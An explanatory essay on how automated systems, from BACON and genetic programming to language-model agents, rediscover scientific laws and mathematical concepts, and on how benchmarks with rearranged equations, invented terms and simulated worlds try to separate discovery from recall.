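Ordinary regression starts with a formula of a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts only its constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. Most programs store a formula as a tree, with variables or constants at the ends and operations everywhere else. *DIGEST* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sin(x₁) + x₂, whose tree has a plus sign at the top. One branch leads to the sine and then to x₁, and the other to x₂.

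The number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of operations. With two variables, one adjustable constant and the four arithmetic operations, there are about 31 million trees containing five operations and about 3 quadrillion containing ten, though many of these are the same formula written differently. Programs therefore search only some of them. In genetic programming, the most common method, the program starts with a population of random formulas, keeps those that fit the data best, swaps branches between them, makes random changes and repeats. It usually also penalises long formulas, because a long enough formula can fit any data.

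### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON was a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon and others. The first version applied one simple rule to two columns of numbers. It divided one column by the other if they rose together, and multiplied them if one rose while the other fell. The result became a new column, and the program continued until it found a column that was constant. *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data* (Miller and Banerjee, 2025) describes and reimplements this rule.

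The rule works on the real planets. *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019) lists their modern distances and periods. Below, D is a planet's average distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's, P is its period in years, and the other columns use unrounded figures.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
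| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet to within about 0.1%. The program has reached Kepler's third law in three steps.

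Real measurements are never perfectly constant, so the user has to set a tolerance. Suppose the table contained only Venus, Earth and Mars, and the program accepted any column whose values all lay within 25% of their average. It would stop at D/P and wrongly report that a planet's period is proportional to its distance. Miller and Banerjee follow Langley in counting a success if at least one combination of settings produces the right law. But a user who didn't already know the law would have to choose among the laws that different settings produced.

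The choice of data also gave the original runs a lot of help. Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that the first version of BACON worked on three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which fit Kepler's third law exactly. A later version, BACON.3, used real distances for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn, along with each planet's speed around the Sun in degrees per day. Both versions received only the two relevant quantities. Even the distances depended on an earlier scientific advance, since astronomers could work out the planets' relative distances from the Sun only after Copernicus had put the Sun at the centre.

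In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 volunteers received the two columns of planetary figures without being told what they were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Kepler took decades, so most of the difficulty was probably in arriving at those columns.

BACON's rediscovery of the law of refraction shows why clean data is important too. When light passes from air into water, the sine of its angle before it enters, divided by the sine of its angle afterwards, is always about 1.33. BACON's developers gave the program the sines, not the angles. In their words, "we simply told the system to examine the sines". Heeffer tried the figures that scholars actually had for many centuries, from the *Optics* of Ptolemy, who worked in the second century. For light entering water, they fit this formula perfectly:

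angle in water = (33n − n²)/4 degrees,

where n is the angle in air in tens of degrees. At 80 degrees the formula and the table both give 50, whereas the true figure is about 47.6. Ptolemy, or someone who copied the table, had apparently smoothed the measurements with an arithmetical rule. Kepler worked from a nearly identical medieval table. A program that looks only for patterns in the data would therefore have found the wrong law and fitted it exactly.

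In *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, Langley reports that BACON.3 also recovered versions of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and constant acceleration. It could run several experiments and learn to ignore irrelevant variables, so it depended less on a perfectly chosen table of data.

### Pendulums, textbook equations and planets

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson tracked real springs and pendulums, then used genetic programming to look for combinations of the measurements that stay constant, as energy does. Many formulas are constant for uninteresting reasons, such as sin²θ + cos²θ, which equals 1 whatever the pendulum does. They therefore required a formula to predict how one variable changes relative to another.

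Suppose a pendulum has angle θ and angular speed ω, and a quantity E that depends on both stays constant. Then

dω/dθ = −(∂E/∂θ)/(∂E/∂ω).

For a pendulum of length l, with gravitational acceleration g, the energy is proportional to ½ω² − (g/l)cos θ. The prediction is therefore −(g/l)sin θ/ω, which the program can compare with the measured motion. For sin²θ + cos²θ, both derivatives are zero, so the expression gives no prediction. With this test, the program recovered energy laws even for a double pendulum, which moves chaotically.

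The designers' knowledge still shaped the results. They decided to look for a conserved quantity, an idea that physicists did not apply to energy in general until the 1840s. They also chose the variables. The program tended to find energy laws when they supplied positions and velocities, and equations of motion when they added accelerations.

In the next well-known test, *AI Feynman* (2020), Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark took 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and calculated a table of data from each. Their program first used the variables' units to simplify the problem. It then trained a neural network on the data to look for further simplifications, such as whether two variables matter only through their difference. In the law of gravitation, for instance, the two bodies' six coordinates reduce to three differences. The program recovered all 100 equations, while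 Eureqa, the commercial software based on Schmidt and Lipson's work, recovered 71. Of 20 harder equations, the program recovered 18 and Eureqa recovered 3.

Each table contained exactly the variables in the formula. A later version of the test, SRSD-Feynman, shows that this can help some methods much more than others. It has 120 equations, each posed once with only the right variables and once with irrelevant ones added. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare published scores on both forms in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*. PySR, a widely used genetic programming tool, closely fitted 57 equations with the right variables but only 11 with the extra ones. DSR, which trains a neural network to propose formulas, fitted 51 with the right variables and 52 with the extra ones.

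In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the large moons. The network learned a number for each body, which served as its mass, and a function for the force between any two bodies. Symbolic regression then turned that function into a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, with force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

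This was much harder than BACON's task because the network was not given the masses or the forces. But the researchers built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that the laws are the same in every place and direction. Newton had to work out this framework as well as the force. The positions also came from a NASA service that calculates orbits by fitting modern equations of gravity to observations. The law the network was meant to find had therefore already shaped the data, even though the network had never processed any text about it.

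### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a network that did not have Newton's laws of motion built in. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. A model that had learned something like Newton's mechanics should need few examples to do this.

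The model did badly. Symbolic regression on its predicted forces produced complicated formulas that looked nothing like Newton's law and differed between samples of solar systems. The researchers concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb that work for prediction but don't carry over to related problems.

This isn't very surprising, since a planet orbiting one dominant sun repeats nearly the same ellipse. A model can continue the ellipse from past positions without representing any force, much as Kepler could predict orbits before Newton. The model may have held some information about forces that the brief further training didn't bring out. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to accept accurate prediction as proof that a system has found the underlying law.

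### When the system has read the textbook

Newer methods use a language model to propose formulas and a numerical program to fit the constants. The model can use variable names to narrow the search. If a column is called "angle", the model might try a sine early. But it may also recognise the problem and write down the published formula, so recall becomes a serious concern again.

Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ACES*, looked for signs of recall in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Over 100 rounds, they showed the model its best formula so far and the size of its error, and it proposed improvements. It recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations exactly, and its errors fell almost to zero in the first few rounds, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of recall. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because some of the equations are as simple as force equals charge times field,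 and any good method would find those quickly.

Abhyankar and colleagues have stronger evidence from renaming variables. On ODEBench, a set of 63 systems of differential equations, the model exactly recovered 17 with the original names. It recovered 2 from the same data when they replaced the names with labels such as x₀ and removed the scientific terms from the prompt. They didn't try this on the Feynman equations, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 31 the model would still have recovered.

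Renaming also removes useful information. A model that doesn't know it is looking at a chemical reaction has no reason to prefer the kinds of mathematical terms that chemists use. Jin and colleagues found that language-model methods do poorly when they have only the numbers. On 12 artificial formulas with no scientific meaning, the best language-model method recovered about 30%, while the best conventional search recovered 93%. The language-model methods had smaller search budgets, however.

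Abhyankar and colleagues' own system, LLM-ACES, therefore uses the language model only to suggest which operations to allow. PySR then fits several candidate formulas, and the system requests new data from a starting point where the formulas' predictions differ most. With the names removed, it recovered an average of 70.8% of the component equations in ODEBench. A version of PySR that requested its own data without a language model recovered 62.3%, and ordinary PySR, limited to data from one starting point, recovered 18.7%. The extra data seems to have helped much more than the language model did. It also reduced the designer's influence, because the designer no longer chose all the data.

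### Rearranged equations and invented terms

To distinguish the effects of recall from those of lost context, testers need formulas that the model can't have read. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen et al., 2025) contains 239 problems created by two methods.

The first method rearranges known equations. Feynman's lectures give the energy of an oscillator as

E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x².

Shojaee and colleagues make E one of the inputs and ask for ω instead, so the target becomes

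ω = √(4E/(mx²) − ω₀²).

If m = 2, x = 1, ω₀ = 4 and ω = 3, the original equation gives E = 12.5. The rearranged equation takes E = 12.5, with the same m, x and ω₀, and gives ω = 3. The data is the same with its columns swapped, but the formula is less familiar. The researchers produced 471 candidates from 100 equations, then dropped 53 that they couldn't solve for the new output and 307 that were too complicated. The remaining 111 make up LSR-Transform.

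A model that recognises the oscillator could still recall its usual equation and rearrange it with a line of algebra. Shojaee and colleagues excluded problems that one small model could solve without seeing any data, but GPT-4o-mini found the right formula for 7.2% of the rest without data. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) leaves out this half of the benchmark because the rearranged equations may still contain clues that a model recognises from training.

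The second method, which produced the other 128 problems, adds invented terms to standard ones. GPT-4o suggests both kinds for a given subject. For a chemical with concentration A, a standard term for the rate of change is −kA, and one of the invented terms is kA²/(1 + βA⁴). A target could then be

dA/dt = −k₁A − k₂A²/(1 + βA⁴).

With β = 1, the invented part of this reaction is strongest at A = 1 and weakens at higher and lower concentrations. GPT-4o also judged whether each problem was new, and two experts checked that it was plausible. For problems that unfold over time, the designers calculated the behaviour numerically and kept the last tenth of the period to test whether a formula holds beyond the data. This set, called LSR-Synth, has 129 problems in later versions.

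### What the scores measure

The benchmark scores a formula on how closely it fits held-back data and on whether an LLM judge decides it has the same form as the true equation. The next table compares the best original scores with the highest scores that later work appears to have reached.

| Problems | Measure | Original, 2025 | Best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged equations | Right formula | 31.5% | 42.3% |
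| Rearranged equations | Within 10% of the data | 50.5% | 80.2% |
| Invented terms | Right formula | About 13.5% | 19.8% |
| Invented terms | Within 1% of the data | Not reported | 79.1% |

The 13.5% is an average over all four sciences in the set. The best result Shojaee and colleagues report, 28.1%, was for materials science alone, and the best chemistry score was 11.1%. The 42.3% comes from *Think like a Scientist* (Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that looks for properties such as symmetry before searching for an equation. *InsightSR* (2026) reports the 80.2%, and Li and colleagues reached the 79.1%.

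Scores for finding the right formula are hard to compare because different papers use different judges. Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o, which agreed with people on 94.6% of a sample of 130. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 and reports single-digit scores for every method it tested. It also describes a common mistake in which the judge changes the constants in the true equation. Setting a constant to zero can remove a whole term, which makes an answer without that term look correct. The rise from 13.5% to 19.8% may therefore understate or overstate progress.

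The system that achieved the 19.8% used no language model to find the formulas. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote out a fixed list of simple terms, such as powers, exponentials and products of two variables. The list has 60 terms for a problem with three variables. Their program adds whichever term improves the fit most, refits all the constants, and repeats this up to five times. It never receives the variables' names or meanings.

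This program fitted 77.7% of the problems to within 1% at nearly all test points. But only 39.5% of its formulas stayed extremely accurate beyond the range of the original data, and 19.8% had the right form.

Yao and colleagues then replaced the list with terms that a language model proposed, and the share of good fits fell to 49.8%. Of the 257 successful runs with the model's terms, 254 were on problems that the fixed list also solved with the same data. Adding the model's terms to the full list made almost no difference. When the researchers cut the list to simple powers and products, it solved only 27.5% of the problems, and adding the model's terms raised this to 58.1%. The model supplied useful scientific knowledge, but the full list already contained most of it. The complete equations in LSR-Synth are new, but their parts are mostly familiar, including the powers and division in the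 chemical example. A good score on these problems is therefore weak evidence that a system can come up with a new kind of term.

Yao and colleagues also removed the names from the language model's input, which helps to interpret the ODEBench result. This reduced the share of correct formulas found with the model's terms alone by two-thirds, from 8.1% to 2.7%. Recall of the complete formulas can't explain that drop, because nobody had published these equations. The drop on ODEBench was nearly nine-tenths, so lost context could account for much of it, and recall perhaps for the rest. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different procedures and kinds of equations.

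The language model running the search also contributed little to Li and colleagues' 79.1% score. They had GPT-5.5 attempt problems from LLM-SRBench, diagnose its failures and write new numerical tools, which a smaller model then learned to use. Running every tool in a fixed order, without a model, solved 77.5% of the LSR-Synth problems. Because GPT-5.5 developed the tools on these same problems, part of the score may come from tailoring the tools to them.

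The improved tools also did better on SRSD-Feynman, which Li and colleagues kept out of the tools' development. Run without a model, they fitted 62.1% of its problems, compared with 33.3% for the original tools. This is good evidence that the tools are useful more widely, but weaker evidence of discovery, because GPT-5.5 had almost certainly read the Feynman equations before it wrote the tools. Li and colleagues inspected the tools for formulas specific to the benchmarks, but a general tool can still favour the kinds of formulas physicists already use. Testers can guard against that more directly by changing the laws in an invented world.

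## Finding laws in invented worlds

If a researcher makes up a law for a test, no textbook states it, so a model can't recall it. The researcher can therefore test a leading model without removing any of its training text or trying to make it forget anything. The model can also run experiments, because a simulation of the invented world can calculate the result of almost any measurement the model requests.

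Invented laws don't fully prevent a model from relying on its training either. Designers usually make a new law by changing a real one, so a model may have already learned the original law and most of the parts of the new one. It may also have learned the real law so well that it fails to detect the change.

### Gravity with a different exponent

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the exponents and operations in 12 familiar laws of physics to make 108 new ones. In one of them, gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². The model sets the masses and the distance, and a simulation returns the force.

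In the real world, doubling the distance divides the force by 4. In this one it divides the force by 2^1.5, or about 2.83. A model that keeps the masses fixed can therefore find the exponent from two clean measurements:

exponent = log(F₁/F₂) / log(r₂/r₁).

The harder tasks change the law further and place it inside a larger system, where other equations, supplied in the prompt, also affect the output. GPT-5 found the right form of the law in 75.9% of the 324 tasks, with 90.3% on the easiest group and 40.3% on the hardest. GPT-4.1 found it in 5.8%. Even slight noise in the measurements lowered accuracy sharply. A Python interpreter helped the weaker models but made some of the stronger ones worse, apparently because they stopped exploring once they had a formula that fitted fairly well.

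GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The test also gives the model a lot of help. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the model knows the relevant variables from the start. In the gravity example, it then mostly has to find one number.

### Hidden variants of published laws

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more demanding test, SciLaws-Bench, with 118 problems from six disciplines, based on 381 papers and about 8 million data points. Each problem has a "real" version, in which the model receives existing data and tries to beat the best published formula, and a "parallel" version, in which it has to find a hidden law by querying a simulator.

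Each hidden law began as a published formula. Several AI agents proposed changes to it, and a judge chose among those that passed scientific checks, favouring simple and plausible ones. In one problem, the change added a term for the energy that earthquake waves lose as they travel through rock. The researchers then fitted the law's constants to the real data and added noise based on the scatter in that data. The model being tested starts with no measurements and gets up to ten rounds of queries, which together allow about as many different measurements as there were in the original training data.

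An LLM judge compares the model's formula with the hidden law and gives one of five scores:

- 0 for an invalid or unrelated formula
- 0.25 for the right variables or the general trend
- 0.5 for the published formula
- 0.75 for the published formula plus most of the added terms
- 1 for the complete hidden law

The table shows the average scores for seven of the 14 models. The last column gives the share of published formulas that each model could write down without seeing any data.

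| Model | Score for structure | Published formulas recalled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 72.5% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3% | 34.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.1% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.7% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5% | 15.3% |

A model that found nothing new and submitted the published formula every time would still score 50%, so the share of hidden laws found in full is more informative. GPT-6 found 42% of them, GPT-4o-mini found none, and the average across all 14 models was about 12%. On the problems where GPT-6 missed the complete law, it scored about 52% on average, roughly what it would have got by submitting the published formula.

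The judge's individual scores are also rough. In a sample, only two-thirds exactly matched the consensus of five experts, though 98.5% were within one level. Many of these errors should cancel out over 118 problems, and GPT-6's 14-point lead over GPT-5.5 is probably too large to be due to chance in which problems the researchers chose. Every model with adjustable reasoning effort ran at a medium setting, so the scores may understate what the best models can do.

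### Does recall explain the successes?

For the recall audit, Huang and colleagues gave each model the names, units and typical ranges of the variables, but no data, and asked for the standard formula. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of a model's five attempts had the right form. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all 14 models, 61 by only some and 46 by none. The formulas are much less familiar than those in textbook-equation tests. GPT-6 recalled 76.0% of the AI Feynman equations under the same procedure, more than twice its rate on these formulas.

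Recall helped models find the published part of a hidden law. They found at least this part in 92% of attempts on the 11 formulas that every model recalled, and in 61% of attempts on the 46 that no model recalled. But they found the complete law in only 12% to 13% of attempts, whether or not the formula was well known. For example, all 14 models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, but none found the complete variant.

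This is good evidence that recall of the published formulas doesn't explain the complete successes. It doesn't rule out recall of the variants, which the audit didn't test. The selection process ensured that a hidden law differed from the formula it started from, but somebody may have published the same variant elsewhere. One problem concerned how a crystal's refractive index n depends on the wavelength λ of light. GPT-5.5 measured 14 simulated crystals, tried several standard formulas and correctly found the hidden law:

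n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ².

Optics researchers already use this form, with a negative D, for crystals such as beta barium borate. GPT-5.5 had to establish that the formula fitted better than the alternatives, but it could have known the formula beforehand. Repeating the audit with the hidden variants as the targets would show how often this happens.

In the real version, models beat the best published formula on 36% of the problems where no model recalled the formula, but on only 12% of those where every model did. Perhaps a model that recalls a good formula stops looking for a better one. Famous laws may also be harder to improve on, because generations of scientists have already refined them.

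### A good fit can be bad science

Huang and colleagues scored answers to the real version separately for fit and scientific validity. The fit score is 0.5 for matching the best published formula and 1 for perfect predictions on held-back data. The validity score is the share of a list of scientific requirements that the formula meets, such as levelling off where theory requires it or never giving a negative quantity. Formulas that hide large numbers of fitted constants get zero for validity.

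One problem concerned how readily gold nuclei capture neutrons of different energies. Capture rises to a sharp peak, called a resonance, at particular energies. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula of any model, with a fit score of 0.73, but it included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that is not in the data. An extra peak adds adjustable constants, which can compensate for errors elsewhere in the formula. The formula met two of the five requirements and failed the check for smuggled constants, so its validity score was zero.

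Fit and validity were only weakly related. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was more valid in 53.6% of cases, counting ties in validity as half. If fit and validity were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. Even when the difference in fit was large, it rose only to 66.4%.

Nor does good fit mean that a model has found the right structure. In a problem about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the hidden law was a constant plus an exponential. GPT-5.5 made seven rounds of measurements and tried an exponential, but then submitted a quadratic:

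CO₂ = 369.4 + 1.880x + 0.01375x²,

where x is the number of years since 2000. An exponential with the same value, slope and curvature in 2000 stays within about 4 parts per million of this quadratic from 1958 to 2026, the range the model could measure. By 2100 it is about 100 parts per million higher. The quadratic tracked the data well and scored only 0.25 for structure.

Models also failed to submit the best formulas they had tried. In the real version, GPT-5.4-mini's submitted formulas averaged 0.14 lower on fit than the best ones it had tried. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 0.03 to 0.04, so better selection explains part of their lead on fit.

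### Slipping back to ordinary physics

A model in an invented world also has to set aside physics it knows to be true. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested this with three worlds described in everyday language. He pre-registered the test, fixing the questions and grading rules before collecting any answers. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every world five times. In each attempt, they had to infer rules from 10 to 12 observations, restate them precisely and use them to predict new cases. An attempt failed if any step failed.

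In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops as soon as they let go. Six of the 15 attempts passed. Gemini usually reverted to the real law, in which force produces acceleration. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five of its attempts, but three failed because the list of rules was repetitive or poorly organised. Nine of the 15 attempts would have passed if the lists had not been judged on repetition and organisation.

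Six of 15 also passed in a world that follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises on its own. Many books describe Aristotle's physics, usually to explain why it is wrong, so this world isn't really invented. The models tended to bring in later ideas such as density. But the grading was strict, and counted a later idea as used even when a model mentioned it only to reject it.

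No attempt passed in "Decay World", where everything measurable is supposed to shrink by 1% per second. A spring that first swings 10 cm should swing 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 cm, after 100 seconds. In 60 numerical predictions, the models never got the direction of change wrong, but they got its size wrong in 23. The most common error was applying the 1% decay to energy. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so the spring in this example would still swing about 6 cm after 100 seconds.

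The score of zero understates how well the models did, because each attempt required four correct numerical predictions. At a success rate of 62% per prediction, only about one attempt in seven would get all four right if the errors were independent. The rule also can't apply to every measurement. When a pendulum's swing narrows by 1%, geometry makes the height it reaches fall by about 2%. Some of the wrong answers may therefore reflect uncertainty about which quantities the rule covers.

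The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. When Zhang asked them to review attempts that contained an earlier error, they said there was none at least two-thirds of the time.

### Worlds with hidden particles

In the tests so far, the model receives the relevant variables or a list of observations that point to the law. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, built 22 simulated worlds where the agent must work out more for itself, including whether the world contains something it can't see. Some worlds have forces that fade unusually fast or change with time, and others have invisible particles or an extra dimension. The researchers published 11 worlds and kept the other 11 private so that later models can't train on them.

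The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each, it places particles, chooses when to measure them, and receives their velocities and slightly noisy positions. Its prompt includes a warning that the laws may differ from those of our universe. At the end, it submits a program that predicts motion and a short explanation of the physics. The agent passes if the program's error is below 10% of the natural spread in the particles' positions and an LLM judge gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10 against criteria written by experts.

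Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing half of the worlds at least once in five attempts, while GPT-5.5 passed 36.4%. On a single attempt, they passed 26.4% and 21.7% respectively. The single-attempt rate is closer to what a scientist could use, because someone who didn't already know the law couldn't check five rival theories against the correct answer. GPT-5.5 had the lower prediction error but a slightly lower average explanation score, so a better fit again did not come with better understanding.

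The choice of experiments could decide whether the model found the law. In one world, the force between two particles alternates between attraction and repulsion. Opus 4.7 saw signs of oscillation in one run, measured over longer periods and found the law. In another run, it measured over shorter and shorter periods, during which the force hardly changes, and confidently submitted a law with a constant attraction.

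Requiring both prediction and explanation stops an agent from passing with a well-fitted formula that it doesn't understand, but it can also fail an agent that has found the law. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the force correctly but failed on prediction because their programs mishandled a particle travelling straight through the centre.

One world is flat and contains 20 visible particles, ten invisible ones and five probes that the agent controls. The pull of each source weakens as 1/r. This pull acts on the probes, but they exert none. An agent could find the invisible particles by releasing a probe at rest, measuring its initial acceleration and subtracting the pull of the visible particles. The remainder would be close to zero everywhere if there were no invisible particles. Near an invisible particle, it would be large and point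 towards the particle, so measurements from several sides would show where the particle was. Astronomers used similar reasoning to locate Neptune in 1846 from unexplained movements of Uranus.

GPT-5.5 did find that the visible particles couldn't account for the motion. In one run, it added a pull towards the centre that grows with distance, as if each probe were attached to a spring. The guess was reasonable, because in a flat world with a 1/r force, an evenly spread disc of invisible matter would produce exactly such a pull on a probe inside it. But GPT-5.5 treated the pull as a basic feature of the world and didn't look for a cause. A smooth pull also can't reproduce a probe's sharp deflections as it passes an individual particle. The program's predictions were far off, and the explanation scored 2 out of 10.

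Opus 4.7 came closer to detecting the invisible particles. In one run, it measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain, but attributed it to noise and the chaotic effects of close encounters. Neither model proposed invisible particles in any run. In another world, the visible particles belong to three types that pull or push with different strengths. Both models submitted a single strength for all the particles in every run, although Opus 4.7 had worked out different strengths in two runs and then dismissed them as overfitting.

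The same model can do much better with a different procedure. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 keep several rival explanations, choose experiments for which those explanations predicted different results, and write down the predictions beforehand. It then revised the explanations that failed. On a set of 11 worlds, the number it passed within five attempts rose from three (27.3%) to seven (63.6%), and its pass rate on a single attempt rose from 7.3% to 56.4%. Much of the earlier failure was therefore due to how GPT-5.5 approached the task.

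This doesn't show that the procedure overcomes the problem of invisible particles. Every run by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed on prediction in four of the 11 public worlds, and an agent could pass seven worlds without solving any of those four. The procedure also lists adding an unseen factor as a permitted revision, which is a useful hint in a world with invisible matter. Testers could measure how much such a hint helps by running the invisible-particle world with and without a sentence saying that some particles may be invisible. If the hint alone made most runs succeed, the agents' main difficulty would be thinking of invisible particles in the first place.

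The general warning about unfamiliar laws is also a hint, and it may lead an agent to report strange physics where there is none. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a sensible control for this: a simulated room with ordinary physics, three balls and a grey tile that has no effect. Each of the other basic scenes changes one law. A model that reports a new law in the ordinary room, or claims that the tile does something, deserves less credit for its discoveries elsewhere.

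### Are these laws new enough?

The main objection to these tests is that an altered law only recombines known forms, so a model that tries enough combinations will eventually find it without needing a new concept. Wiemann and colleagues criticize NewtonBench along these lines, saying that it changes the parameters of known laws but keeps their general form. This understates the changes, some of which replace one operation with another, such as addition with multiplication. But the objection is largely right about the test's difficulty, because a model never has to think of a quantity that the prompt hasn't named.

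It applies to SciLaws-Bench too, because the added terms are mostly of kinds that scientists already use. Still, the search is hard when there are many familiar parts to combine and the data is noisy, and the average model found only one complete law in eight. It is less clear how much scientific insight the search takes. On the made-up equations discussed in the previous section, a simple program with a fixed list of terms did better than one that relied on a language model's suggestions. Huang and colleagues didn't compare their models with conventional symbolic regression. If such a program found 40% of the hidden laws with the same number of queries, GPT-6's 42% would be much weaker evidence of scientific reasoning.

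The worlds with invisible particles are a better answer to the objection. No search through formulas for the visible particles can find the correct law, because that law refers to something that isn't in the data. The agent has to propose that it exists. But proposing unseen objects is an old idea in physics, and both models were surely trained on text about dark matter and the discovery of Neptune. Success would show a valuable ability to recognise, without being told, when a known idea applies. Both models' failures are more telling because they already had the idea they needed.

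To explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, some astronomers searched for another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. It didn't exist, and general relativity later explained the discrepancy. A designer can build one world with a hidden planet and another where gravity follows a different formula, and test whether an agent can tell them apart. But a designer in 1900 couldn't have built a world of curved spacetime, or written the criteria for grading an explanation of it, without first having the concept. Invented worlds keep the particular law out of a model's training data, but people already have the concepts needed to describe it, and a leading model has probably read about them.

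## Rediscovering mathematical concepts and theorems

A program that explores mathematics doesn't need training text. Its designer can start it from a few axioms, which keeps out every published theorem, and a proof checker can confirm its results without an LLM judge. But the checker only establishes that a statement follows from the axioms, and most statements that do are uninteresting.

Mathematicians define concepts, state theorems worth proving, and prove them. For example, someone first had to define a prime as a whole number with exactly two divisors. Someone then had to suggest that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order, before anyone could prove it. Language models have now proved famous conjectures, but people had already chosen the concepts and stated the conjectures. Tests that withhold mathematical knowledge from training mostly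 examine whether a system can find the concepts and statements itself.

### AM's route from sets to primes

The best-known early attempt is AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis in the 1970s. Lenat explains in *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979) that AM started with 115 concepts, mainly about finite sets, and more than 200 rules of thumb. The rules proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or loosening its definition, and attached reasons to each. AM repeatedly carried out the task with the best reasons. It could make conjectures but could not prove them.

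AM reached numbers by comparing collections of objects. Few of them were equal, which triggered a rule for loosening definitions with very few examples. One looser version of equality was "has the same length as". Another rule, CANONIZE, then put collections of the same length into a standard form by replacing every item with the letter T, as Haase describes in *Discovery Systems* (1987). For example, (cat, dog) and (red, blue) both become (T, T). These rows of Ts behave like whole numbers, and joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) to get five Ts amounts to addition.

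Another rule, for any function whose outputs can be ranked, suggested studying the inputs that give extreme outputs. If the function lists a number's divisors, one extreme is numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with two are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation. It also restricted addition to primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

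### How much Lenat had supplied

In *Evaluating AM* (1978), a chapter of his thesis, Lenat calls the rules "compiled hindsight" and warns that they "might unconsciously encode a path" to ideas he already knew. He explains the rule about extremes, for example, by starting from the primes and asking which general rule could have led someone to them. We should expect rules collected this way to lead back to the primes.

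The same rule also led AM to define numbers at the other extreme, those with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six, and 60, which has twelve. AM then found a pattern in their prime factors. Lenat later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915 and found the same pattern. This is probably AM's best result as a withholding test, because Lenat couldn't have designed his rules to find a concept he didn't know.

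Much of AM's other output was poor. *Evaluating AM* reports that it defined about 200 new concepts, of which about 130 were reasonable to explore and two dozen were significant. One failure was an operation that checks whether two things are equal and then inserts the word "True" or "False" into a third.

The programming language helped too. AM made new concepts by changing short pieces of code in LISP, and Lenat (1983) came to think that this worked only because LISP is so closely related to mathematics. Here is a typical LISP definition in words:

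Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal.

Deleting the words "their first items are equal and" turns this into a test of whether two lists have the same length. That single deletion takes the program most of the way from equality to number. In a less suitable language, a random deletion would usually produce nonsense. Lenat and Brown discuss this role of representation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* and ask "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries.

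Haase raises a more specific objection about the step to numbers. AM used CANONIZE only once, for this step, and the rule's code could recognise only a few simple relationships between lists. Lenat then named the rows of Ts "Numbers". If the rule worked only for the step Lenat wanted, he came close to supplying that step himself.

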